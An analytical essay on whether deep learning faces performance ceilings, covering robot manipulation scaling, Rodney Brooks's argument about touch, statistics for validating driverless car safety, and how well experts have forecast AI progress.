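For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues at Tsinghua University collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 real-world trials of tasks such as pouring water. Performance in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same place hardly helped. Policies for two tasks, trained on data from 32 places, succeeded in about 90% of trials in new places. Four people could collect that data in an afternoon.

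This was encouraging for reaching 90% reliability, but going further depends on how quickly the failure rate falls as data is collected in more places. If it fell with the inverse square root of the number of places, for example, cutting failures from 10% to 1% would take 3,200 places instead of 32, and reaching 0.1% would take 320,000. A company could collect data in 3,200 kitchens, but it could probably reach 320,000 only by selling robots to the kitchens' owners.

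Later experiments also found that varied training data helps. The Toyota team found in simulation that broader training data steadily improved performance on new tasks when there were few demonstrations of those tasks. When Ai and colleagues retrained π0.7 without the most varied fifth of their robot data, it did much worse on new tasks than a version trained without a random fifth. Neither result provides a formula that could be extrapolated to 99.9% or 99.99% reliability. Toyota measured partial progress through a task because complete successes were too rare.

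It is also hard to know what counts as a new task for a robot. π0.7 learned to put a sweet potato into an air fryer, which Physical Intelligence had not deliberately taught it. Exame reports a success rate of 5% without instructions and 95% with a person guiding it. But The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* found that the training data included a robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. The company considers the two situations quite different but admits that it has too much data to be sure which tasks are new.

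Generalist's GEN-1.5, from August 2026, is a more striking example. Li Yuan describes a robot that learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks onto it with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. The model can also attempt a task after watching a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its weights. Generalist says the demonstration works like a reminder of something the model can nearly do already. Such generalisation could improve the scaling exponent, since a robot that can use a banana as a brush needs fewer examples of brushes. However, a few successes don't show how often the model succeeds.

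A home robot can also practise after it arrives, which a scaling law for new places doesn't account for. If learning a task in a particular kitchen takes 600 attempts of 200 seconds each, the robot needs about 33 hours of practice. Today's procedure needs someone to judge the attempts and put things back, and few owners would spend 33 hours per task doing that. If robots learn to do both themselves, they will adapt to an unfamiliar home within a few days.

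### Rodney Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks most of these companies are collecting the wrong data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argued that robots can't learn to use their hands well from pictures and movements alone, because human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He cites an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a woman lit a match in about seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could see normally and had years of practice at lighting matches.

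Brooks also argues from history that deep learning succeeded with speech and pictures after engineers had spent decades working out how to record them and which parts of the signal to keep. He says nobody has done the same for touch, and that there is no internet-scale collection of touch recordings to learn from.

The case is strongest where the right action depends on something that only touch reveals. If a glass starts to slip before the camera can see it move, no policy that relies only on the camera can tighten its grip in time. That error is irreducible for that input, even with half a million hours of video. The people performing the tasks in Generalist's data moved partly in response to what they felt, but a network that doesn't receive the same sensations can't always infer the reasons for their movements.

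The companies' best reply is what their robots can already do. π0.7 gets only camera images and the positions of its joints, and works with simple two-fingered grippers. It still peels vegetables, turns shirts inside out and makes espresso, which includes pressing down the ground coffee. Joint positions also carry some information about force. A robot's motor typically pushes harder the further a joint is from where it should be, so

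force ≈ stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

A robot can get information about force without measuring it. If its gripper has been commanded to close but stops with the fingers four centimetres apart, it is squeezing something four centimetres wide. Wrist cameras can show cloth stretching and fruit denting. In reinforcement learning, the success or failure of an attempt indicates whether the robot used the right force.

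This answers the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that such robots will learn hardly anything useful, but not the version about human-level dexterity. Friction in the joints hides small forces, so the formula won't show when a glass is just starting to slip. The companies have also chosen tasks that two stiff fingers can do.

Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced remote operators to fold shirts with a large industrial robot that none of them had used for folding. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7, which had no folding data from that robot either, succeeded 80% of the time. The model matched human experts, as the company says, but the same people could surely fold a shirt with their own hands nearly every time. Much of the gap must come from the robot and its controls, including whatever the operators couldn't feel, so a better network alone might not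 close it.

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks predicts that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", and he will review the prediction every January. He also predicts that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. The dexterity prediction can be checked only roughly, because "pathetic" has no precise threshold. If a robot folded laundry with 99.99% reliability but couldn't button a shirt, both Brooks and his critics could claim to be right.

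The companies expect steady gains from more data and practice. Generalist predicts that each generation of its models will make a wider range of physical tasks practical. Amin and colleagues call reinforcement learning "perhaps the most direct path" to performance good enough for real use. Neither says which tasks will reach a given level of reliability, or when.

A fairer test would use jobs that people do mostly by feel, such as finding a key in a pocket, fastening a button or plugging in a cable behind a cupboard. Researchers could train the same network on these jobs with and without touch sensors. If the version without touch reaches 99%, Brooks is wrong about what robots need. If only the version with touch does, he is right that robots need touch data, but the limit comes from the sensors, and deep learning can still get past it. His argument would count against deep learning itself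 only if robots with good touch sensors and plenty of practice also stopped improving before 99%.

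## Could a ceiling be detected before it is reached?

If robots with good touch sensors did stop improving, it would be hard to recognise. While a system is still mediocre, its results fit curves that level off at very different heights. Once it is good, it fails so rarely that measuring its failure rate can take years.

### Two curves that agree at first

Suppose that a network's error after training on n units of data follows one of these formulas:

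error = n^(−0.3)

error = 0.05 + 0.95 × n^(−0.33)

Without the added constant, the error falls towards zero. With it, the error never gets below 5%.

| Data n | No floor | Floor at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| 100 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| 1,000 | 0.126 | 0.147 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.060 |

At n = 10 and n = 100, the error curves for the networks with and without a floor differ by less than 3%. A test with 10,000 pictures could easily miss that difference, because at an error of 25% chance typically moves the result by 0.4 percentage points, and the curves are only 0.7 points apart. At n = 1,000,000, the network with a floor makes nearly four times as many errors as the one without.

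Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, ran into this problem with a real image network at Google. They fitted a power law with a floor to the network's ImageNet error over the first 500 million training examples. Scaling exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit almost equally well, with 0.24 fitting best, but 0.40 best predicted the network's error at one to two billion examples.

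Cutting the removable part of the error tenfold takes about 15,000 times the data with an exponent of 0.24, but about 300 times with an exponent of 0.40. A steeper curve also needs a higher floor to pass through the same early points, so in the better forecast the error fell faster but levelled off at a higher value. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a formula by how well it predicts results they left out of the fit.

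### Scaling laws with breaks

Both formulas above assume that one exponent holds throughout. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, allowed it to change. With one change, or break, their formula is

error = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

Here x is the amount of data, computation or model size, and a is the floor. When x is far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the removable error falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. Progress speeds up at the break if c₁ is positive and slows down if it is negative. The constant f controls how sudden the change is.

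On a collection of image classification tasks, a formula with six adjustable constants gave the best predictions in 69% of cases, against 14% for the next best formula. It did so despite the risk that a formula with so many constants would fit old results well but predict new ones badly.

The same researchers found a case where prediction fails. They trained a small network to add four-digit numbers, and its error began to fall much more steeply at about 415 training examples. The formula could predict the rest of the curve only when they gave it results extending to at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without any noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many training runs, they still needed results extending to at least 415. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to predict what happens after a sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the available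 results. The same applies to a sudden slowdown, so a ceiling could be close even if error has fallen steadily for years.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts have been very accurate over short extrapolations. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small networks for particle physics and predicted the loss of five larger ones to within 0.66%. *Skaling* (2026) fitted several formulas to training runs that used less compute, then tested them on 112 runs that used more. Its own formula had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error.

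Formulas that make small errors near the data can still disagree widely about the floor. The best example comes from robot control, where Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained world models, networks that predict how a scene will change when a robot makes a given movement. The robot plans by trying out movements in the model and choosing those that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. The researchers fitted four formulas to results from models with up to two billion weights, then compared the forecasts with results from models with four and eight billion.

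On simulated kitchens, an ordinary power law with a floor missed the larger models' prediction error by 0.0037, and a formula whose exponent changes with computation missed it by 0.0014. Both misses are small compared with the errors themselves, which were around 0.2, but the formulas have very different floors, 0.075 for the power law and 0.171 for the other. At a thousand times the computation of the largest run, they predict errors of about 0.12 and 0.17, so a lot of improvement remains by the first estimate and hardly any by the second. The second formula's better forecast is a reason to prefer its floor, but a weak one, because the test only covered models two to four times larger.

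The results also depend on which training runs are in the sample. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the same kind of law to separate samples of small language models. The fits agreed near the data, but the estimated floor varied "wildly". They write that estimates of the floor aren't reliable until the curve has begun to level off. Uncertainty about the floor even affected a comparison of two network designs, in which one would eventually overtake the other if each had its own floor, but not if both had the same floor.

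Some researchers now forecast a range of possible curves instead of one, as in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025). A range shows the uncertainty in the forecast, though it may be too wide to be useful. According to *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026), uncertainty about the exponent makes a forecast less certain with every tenfold step beyond the data, and estimating the floor as well adds more uncertainty. Neither accounts for a change in the training data or method, which can produce a different curve.

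### Plateaus that ended

The floor in a fitted curve only estimates where one training recipe levels off, although it is often called "irreducible error". Zholus and colleagues reported that their models were close to saturation under the "current training and data budget". They then changed the last phase of training to have the models predict ten steps ahead instead of two and to include some sharper images, and the fitted floor came down. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

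The new recipe made a bigger difference to planning. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. With the new recipe, performance rose clearly with computation, most steeply from about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and levelled off around 10²², when the task was largely solved. With the old recipe, more computation helped only a little, and small models often beat larger ones, so someone who saw only those results could have concluded that scale was nearly useless for the task.

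A plateau sometimes ends without any change of method. When the robot had to push an object towards a target, no model succeeded until training reached about 10²² operations, so ten experiments with less training would all have shown zero success. Yet the models' prediction error had been falling all along. Caballero and colleagues also fitted cases of double descent, in which performance gets worse as networks get larger, then improves again.

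Poor tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the size of the training step. They couldn't see any scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they got an accurate one with 256. A flat curve may therefore mean that nobody has searched hard enough for good settings.

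### The rule of three

These studies measured errors that were common enough to count. A driverless car may go millions of miles between serious failures, so measuring even one point on the curve could take many millions of miles of driving.

Suppose a car has a small probability p of failing in each mile, independently of the other miles. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is

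(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If pn = 3, the probability of no failures in n miles is e^(−3), or about 5%. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. So after n miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to deaths on American roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car was at least as safe, a company would have to drive it 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

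That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths at all. To measure a rate instead of just putting a limit on it, researchers have to count failures. A count of x rare events typically varies by about √x, so getting within a fraction δ of the true rate with 95% confidence takes

x = (1.96/δ)²

failures. For a precision of 20%, that is 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

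*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo based their estimates of billions of miles on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The warning is fair, but Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures, and the rule of three doesn't use it.

A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, about Waymo's pace in mid-2026, would cover the 275 million miles in 16 months, so that distance no longer looks impossible. The same fleet would still need 42 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles.

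Waymo's figures for individual cities show how much a clean record depends on mileage. Its cars had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta up to June 2026, so Waymo reports on its safety page that they had 100% fewer of these crashes than human drivers in all three cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Human rate per million miles | Highest Waymo rate compatible with zero crashes |
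|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the evidence for a large improvement is strong. In Austin, the evidence is just enough to show that Waymo is better than human drivers. In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over the same distance, with a 15% chance of having none, so Waymo's record there is compatible with no improvement.

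### How long it takes to check a repair

The same arithmetic applies when engineers say they have fixed a fault. To show that it now occurs less than once in 10 million miles, they need 30 million miles without a recurrence, which takes a fleet driving 4 million miles a week seven and a half weeks. If the fault recurs once, they need about 47 million miles, or nearly 12 weeks. If the fault can occur only on freeways and the target is set in freeway miles, the same fleet needs 75 weeks without a recurrence if it does a tenth of its driving there.

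The relevant part of the software also has to stay the same, and companies update their cars too often for that. A few weeks without incidents are weak evidence that a repair has worked. The reported repeat incidents after Waymo's June 2026 repair for closed lanes happened in October, more than three months after its cars returned to freeways.

To detect a ceiling, engineers have to measure the failure rate at least twice. Suppose they want to know whether a year's work has halved a failure rate of one in 10 million miles. To tell a halving from chance, they need about 23 failures before the change and 12 after it, which means 230 million miles in each period. At 4 million miles a week, the two periods take more than two years. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate multiplies the miles needed by ten, so the same test starting from one failure in 100 million miles would take more than twenty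 years. A fleet that has stopped improving may therefore look much like one that is improving slowly.

### Testing faster than real driving

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't show safety by test driving alone. GlobalSpec lists simulators, staged scenarios and accelerated testing among the alternatives they suggested. Each saves miles by relying on an assumption that road testing doesn't need.

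Simulation is the cheapest way to accumulate test miles. A company with enough computers can run 30 million virtual miles overnight, but the rule of three then bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. The real failure rate also includes failures in situations that the simulator gets wrong or leaves out. More virtual miles reduce the uncertainty only about failures in situations that it reproduces correctly.

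Near misses are more common than crashes, so engineers can estimate their rate from fewer miles. If a car has 100 near misses for every crash, 300,000 miles without a near miss support the same conclusion about its crash rate as 30 million miles without a crash. This assumes the ratio stays at 100, but a repair can change it. A car that starts braking earlier may have far fewer near misses with vehicles it detects, while still hitting the ones it doesn't detect.

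Engineers can stage a rare event instead of waiting for it to happen. Suppose a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles. If it handled all of 3,000 closures staged on a test track, its failure rate would be below one in 1,000 closures, or one in 10 million miles. But 3,000 closures with the same cones in the same places are closer to one test than to 3,000. The staged closures have to vary as much as real ones, which include closures that police improvise.

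Accelerated testing combines simulation with a way of correcting for the fact that dangerous events are too common in the test. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the cars around the test vehicle to behave dangerously at well-chosen moments. They drive normally most of the time, but now and then one of them cuts in or brakes at a bad moment. If p(x) is the probability of a sequence of events x in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, then

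crash rate = sum over x of p(x) × crash(x) = sum over x of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × crash(x)

where crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. So the researchers multiply each crash by p(x)/q(x). If a dangerous manoeuvre happens in one drive in a million normally and in one in a hundred in the test, each crash it causes counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. This method is called importance sampling.

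Most moments in traffic are uneventful and provide no information about crashes, so the training program discarded them. In one comparison it removed 99.3% of time steps, and without this filtering the surrounding cars learned nothing useful.

In a simulation of short drives on a two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed about 1.6 times per 10 million drives in normal traffic and 3.2 times per thousand among the dangerous drivers. After the correction, the two crash rates agreed, as did the estimates of crash type, crash severity, and near misses. Reaching the same precision took 190 million drives in normal traffic and about 91,000 in the accelerated test, or about 2,100 times fewer.

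Feng and colleagues call the estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected result matches that of their simulation of normal traffic. The simulation is based on recordings of real driving. If drivers in some city cut in ten times as often as in the recordings, the estimated rate of crashes caused by cutting in will be about ten times too low there. If the simulation contains no overturned trucks, p(x) is zero for every drive that includes one, and no choice of q(x) will show how the car handles them. So accelerated testing can measure the frequency of rare combinations of known events, but not of events that nobody has modelled.

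The researchers also put a real car on two test tracks and made it react to simulated traffic. This is a better test of its steering and braking, but a virtual car reflects no light, so the track tests don't show whether the car's cameras would have detected a real vehicle.

Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the same artificial drivers could speed up training as well. They probably could, but a company would then need different ones for the safety test, because a car could learn the habits of the drivers it trained against. KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had practised against but still lost to new ones.

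### Signs of a ceiling

The simplest sign of a ceiling is that each tenfold increase in data reduces the error by a smaller factor than the last. In the example at the start of this section, each tenfold increase halves the error if there is no floor. With a floor at 5%, successive tenfold increases from n = 10 divide the error by 1.9, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. Engineers can look for this pattern by fitting a power law without a floor and checking the residuals, the gaps between the fitted curve and the results. If the newest results lie further and further above the curve, the error is falling more slowly than the fitted power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a pattern in the residuals can also come from the mix of training data or from a fault in the training procedure.

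It is therefore better to make competing forecasts before the next large run. At n = 10,000, the curve without a floor predicts an error of 6.3% and the curve with a floor predicts 9.5%, a difference that an ordinary test can detect. Since forecasts are most trustworthy close to the data, forecasters should increase n tenfold at a time and refit both curves after each step. If the curve with a floor keeps predicting better and its estimated floor stays the same, that is good evidence of a ceiling for the recipe. If the estimated floor drops with every step, the error is probably still falling.

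Researchers have to change the recipe to find out whether the ceiling applies to more than one. The floor in NVIDIA's driving experiments moved when the network got larger, and the one in RoboJEPA moved when the training changed, so neither was a limit of deep learning. If larger networks, different training and more varied data all led to the same floor, the most likely causes would be the sensors and the test. Researchers could check those by adding a sensor and reviewing the answers the test counts as wrong.

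If people can reliably find the answer in the same sensor recordings, a network's error is not irreducible. But human failure doesn't show that the error is irreducible, because a network may still find answers that people can't, as with CIFAR-10's shrunken photographs.

For rare failures, the most useful sign of a ceiling may be how well a fix works in situations the system wasn't trained on. Suppose engineers train a car on 10 layouts of closed lanes, then 100, then 1,000, and test it each time on new layouts. If failures on the new layouts keep falling, progress is slow but real, and the engineers can estimate how many layouts they will need. If the car improves only on the layouts it trained on, collecting more of them won't prepare it for the next improvised roadblock. Engineers can run this test on a track while the car still fails often enough to count, long before they could measure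 the same weakness on the road.

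## How well have experts predicted where the limits lie?

Fitted curves are a poor guide to a distant limit, so people often rely on expert judgement instead. We can check the forecasts that experts dated, but nearly all of these are about when a machine would do something, not the level at which it would stop improving. A wrong date therefore doesn't prove that an expert misjudged a limit.

### A photograph, a bird and a board game

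In October 2012, soon after a deep network won the ImageNet contest, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student, was gloomy about his field. *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) describes a photograph of Barack Obama pressing his foot on a scale while another man weighs himself. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how scales work, realise that the man can't see the foot, and guess how he will feel about the number. Karpathy called the state of computer vision "pathetic" compared with what this requires. He doubted that more data and a better learning algorithm would be enough for computers to understand such a scene, and suspected that they would need bodies and years of experience in the world.

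Karpathy set no date, but he named obstacles that we can check. In March 2023, by then at OpenAI, he reported that the company's GPT-4 could explain the picture, though he worried that his essay was in its training data. GPT-4 had no body and had learned from large amounts of text and images, which is roughly the route he had doubted. He was therefore more wrong about the method than about how far off the ability was, since ten years is a long time in this field.

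In September 2014, the webcomic xkcd showed a programmer who needs a few hours to check whether a photo was taken in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to check whether it shows a bird. PetaPixel's *Flickr Responses to XKCD Challenge* (2014) reported that the photo site Flickr had put both checks online within a month. According to Flickr's *Introducing* post, its vision team had already spent about a year teaching computers to recognise more than 1,000 things. Flickr did need a research team, but the comic's estimate of five years was too pessimistic. Willison (2024), in *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today*, called the bird check "trivially easy".

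Go is the most famous case where predictions were too pessimistic. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at the game. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed "maybe ten years" for a win without a handicap. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. Hassabis (2026), who runs DeepMind, writes that this happened a decade earlier than many experts had thought possible.

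But nobody had surveyed those experts systematically, and some forecasts were much better. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, also said about ten years, which was nearly right, though he wrongly expected chess-style brute force to do it. Go programs had also been gaining about one stone of handicap a year, and in 2012 the best were about five stones short of the top players. Extending that trend gives 2017. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage considered the win in light of this kind of earlier progress, although he also quoted the president of the British Go Association, who called it a "large, sudden jump in strength".

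### Driverless cars by 2020

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has made at least three predictions about self-driving cars that did not come true on time. In 2015 he said that complete autonomy was about two years away. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year.

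Musk was still setting deadlines in 2025. In October, he announced that Tesla's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year, according to Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. By November, the plan was to double the original fleet of 30. Musk also wanted the service in six more cities by the end of 2025, but it reached none of them.

Other carmakers made similar promises. In 2013 Nissan said it would have self-driving cars ready to sell by 2020. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a taxi service by 2021, and General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in large cities in 2019. Ford gave up the project in 2022, and General Motors closed Cruise, its driverless taxi company, in December 2024. Brooks has kept a list of twenty such predictions made by executives by 2017. Eighteen had come due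 by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late.

If each executive had been equally likely to guess too early or too late, the chance of all eighteen guessing too early would be about 1 in 260,000. The guesses weren't independent, though, because the executives were competing and had all heard the same optimistic talk. They also had reasons to name early dates whatever they believed. Brooks notes that many Tesla buyers paid in advance for software that was supposed to let their cars work as taxis. So the list is better evidence about company announcements than about what engineers expected.

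### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton had less of a financial stake in his prediction. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, but added that it might take ten.

On some narrow tasks he was right. In 2020 Google researchers reported that their program had read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists in a controlled comparison. In a later Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-assisted screening found 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

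Hinton's advice was still bad. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology and were struggling to fill their vacancies. Radiologists also examine patients, choose scans and advise other doctors, and when reading scans gets cheaper, doctors may order more of them. A program that finds breast cancer can't report everything else that might be wrong in a chest scan, and radiologists also have to catch rare diseases. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

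His forecast combined a claim about accuracy with a claim about jobs, and the claim about jobs could fail even if the one about accuracy came true. The number of radiologists is therefore poor evidence of a limit to what deep learning can do in perception.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Most forecasters never return to their predictions, but Brooks published a long list on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. He has left the wording unchanged. In most entries, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year.

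| Prediction | No earlier than | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened a driverless service in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within a limited area | 2032 | Waymo has offered something close in San Francisco since 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | 2028 | Waymo served five at the end of 2025 and planned five more for 2026 |
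| A robot that carries a parcel from the van into the house | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
| A robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks | 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task, according to Brooks |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as an expensive product | No laboratory demonstration, according to Brooks |

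Brooks marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. In January 2026 he concluded that they had "held up pretty well" and that he had been slightly too optimistic overall. In a July update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he declared several predictions correct before their dates, including those about 50 cities, parcels and care for the elderly.

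This scoring is generous, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" counts as correct whether the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Someone who predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every technology would get a nearly perfect score. Brooks took more of a risk than that when he doubted, correctly, the many executives who were promising in 2018 that driverless taxis would arrive within three years.

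Brooks predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling that prediction. But he explains in his own scorecard that these models are deep networks with more layers, so it would be fairer to say that the next big thing was more deep learning.

He has also sometimes been too pessimistic. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes his warning that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". None had arrived by late 2026. In January 2026 he thought Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. It launched in Austin that year, although one launch may not be what he meant by realistic deployment.

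### Does a car with remote help drive itself?

Brooks's grades for driverless taxis depend on what "driverless" means. He says that in 2018 everyone took the word to mean a car that needed no human input after the passenger named a destination. Waymo's cars can ask a person what to do, so in 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived ahead of his date but still relies on people behind the scenes. He put Waymo's San Francisco service there instead of admitting that it had come eight years before his earliest date.

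In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a forum discussion that calvinfo posted about Brooks's scorecard, a commenter accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that in California in 2024, Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement and Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, about 28,000. Brooks says that remote help is believed to be needed every few miles.

Both figures could be right, because they count different events. A disengagement happens when someone or something switches off the automated driving during a test. When a remote worker answers a question, the system stays on. The California figure therefore doesn't disprove Brooks's estimate, but he gives no source for it.

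The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave him some support. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs and crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars sent requests for a person to confirm, and the requests came in faster than people could answer them. The cars were evidently relying on people in a situation that Waymo had designed them to handle.

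To settle the dispute, we would need to know how often the cars would have been wrong without help. Suppose a car asks for help every five miles, and its own first choice is right 99.9% of the time. Without help, it would make one extra mistake every 5,000 miles, which is far too many for an unsupervised taxi. If its first choice is right 99.9999% of the time, it would make one extra mistake every 5 million miles, and the help is mostly unnecessary. Waymo could calculate the actual rate from its records.

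In July 2026, Brooks relaxed his definition for the prediction about 50 cities to accept services with remote help, as long as nobody sits in the front seats to supervise. That prediction looks likely to hold under either definition, since Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty during 2027. If he applied the same rule to San Francisco, though, his 2032 prediction would be about eight years too pessimistic. His remaining defence would be that Waymo often chooses where to stop and rarely drops him at his door.

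### Robot hands in 2036

Brooks's newer prediction, that usable robot dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, is harder to check. He added in January 2026 that today's robots are a long way from dexterity that would still be pathetic, so hands could improve markedly without proving him wrong. In 2018 he had hoped that dexterous robot hands would be generally available by 2040. Both can come true only if hands improve very quickly after 2036 or if "dexterous" means much less than human.

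Brooks's complaints about current robots suggest a better test. He says their makers show slow pinch grips, and that none has shown a hand picking up things it can't see or handling several small objects at once. He will have been wrong if, by January 2036, customers can buy a robot that finds a key in a full bag, buttons a shirt and sorts a handful of coins in its palm. The robot would have to do these jobs at close to human speed, without a remote operator, and succeed 99% of the time in independent tests. A filmed demonstration wouldn't be enough, because his prediction is about "deployable" dexterity.

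Even if Brooks turns out to be right, deep learning may not be the cause. Besides his argument about touch, he suggests that learning may be the wrong approach to dexterity altogether, but he concedes that this suggestion "may not hold up". He is confident only that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing.

Brooks cites the head of one humanoid robot company who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Brooks doesn't expect even an expensive robot that can get around almost any home before 2030, so at least one of the two predictions will have proved badly wrong by 2031.

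### What surveys of experts found

A survey avoids the problem of remembering only the most embarrassing forecasts, because researchers record everyone's answers before anyone knows the outcome. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the results in February 2023 with the Brier score, the average over all forecasts of

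(f − o)²

where f is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected it to take two thirds of the time, 0.29. As a group, then, they were only slightly better than a coin toss but leaned neither way.

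The average hides a difference between control tasks and the rest. The researchers had given AI at least an even chance of achieving eight tasks by then, and it had achieved four: grouping unfamiliar objects, sorting long lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The other four were folding laundry as well as people do and three tests of skill at video games, all of which involve control. AI achieved six tasks earlier than forecast, including transcribing speech and making a video from a photograph, and none of the six was a control task. The sample is small, but experts seem to have underestimated progress in perception and overestimated it in control.

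A control task has since shown the opposite pattern. The median forecast for when a robot would beat the best human runners over five kilometres was 2026 in the 2016 survey, and 2032 when Grace repeated the survey in 2022. The Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a robot from the phone maker Honor covered 21 kilometres in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026. At that pace, five kilometres takes about 12 minutes, faster than any person has run it. According to Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026), the previous year's winning robot took two hours and 40 minutes. A half-marathon isn't the race in the survey, but the 2016 forecast was almost exactly right, and the 2022 forecast, made with six more years of evidence, was too pessimistic.

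The second survey's forecasts were poor overall. Alexander found in *Through a Glass Darkly* that nine of the survey's milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. The tasks the researchers expected machines to solve soonest were hardly more likely than the others to be solved first.

Alexander suspects that many respondents named a delay that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. If everyone always says six years and the milestone is reached in 2023, forecasts made in 2016 will look much more accurate than those made in 2022. The forecasts partly fit this pattern, since the median date moved about three years later over the six years between the surveys.

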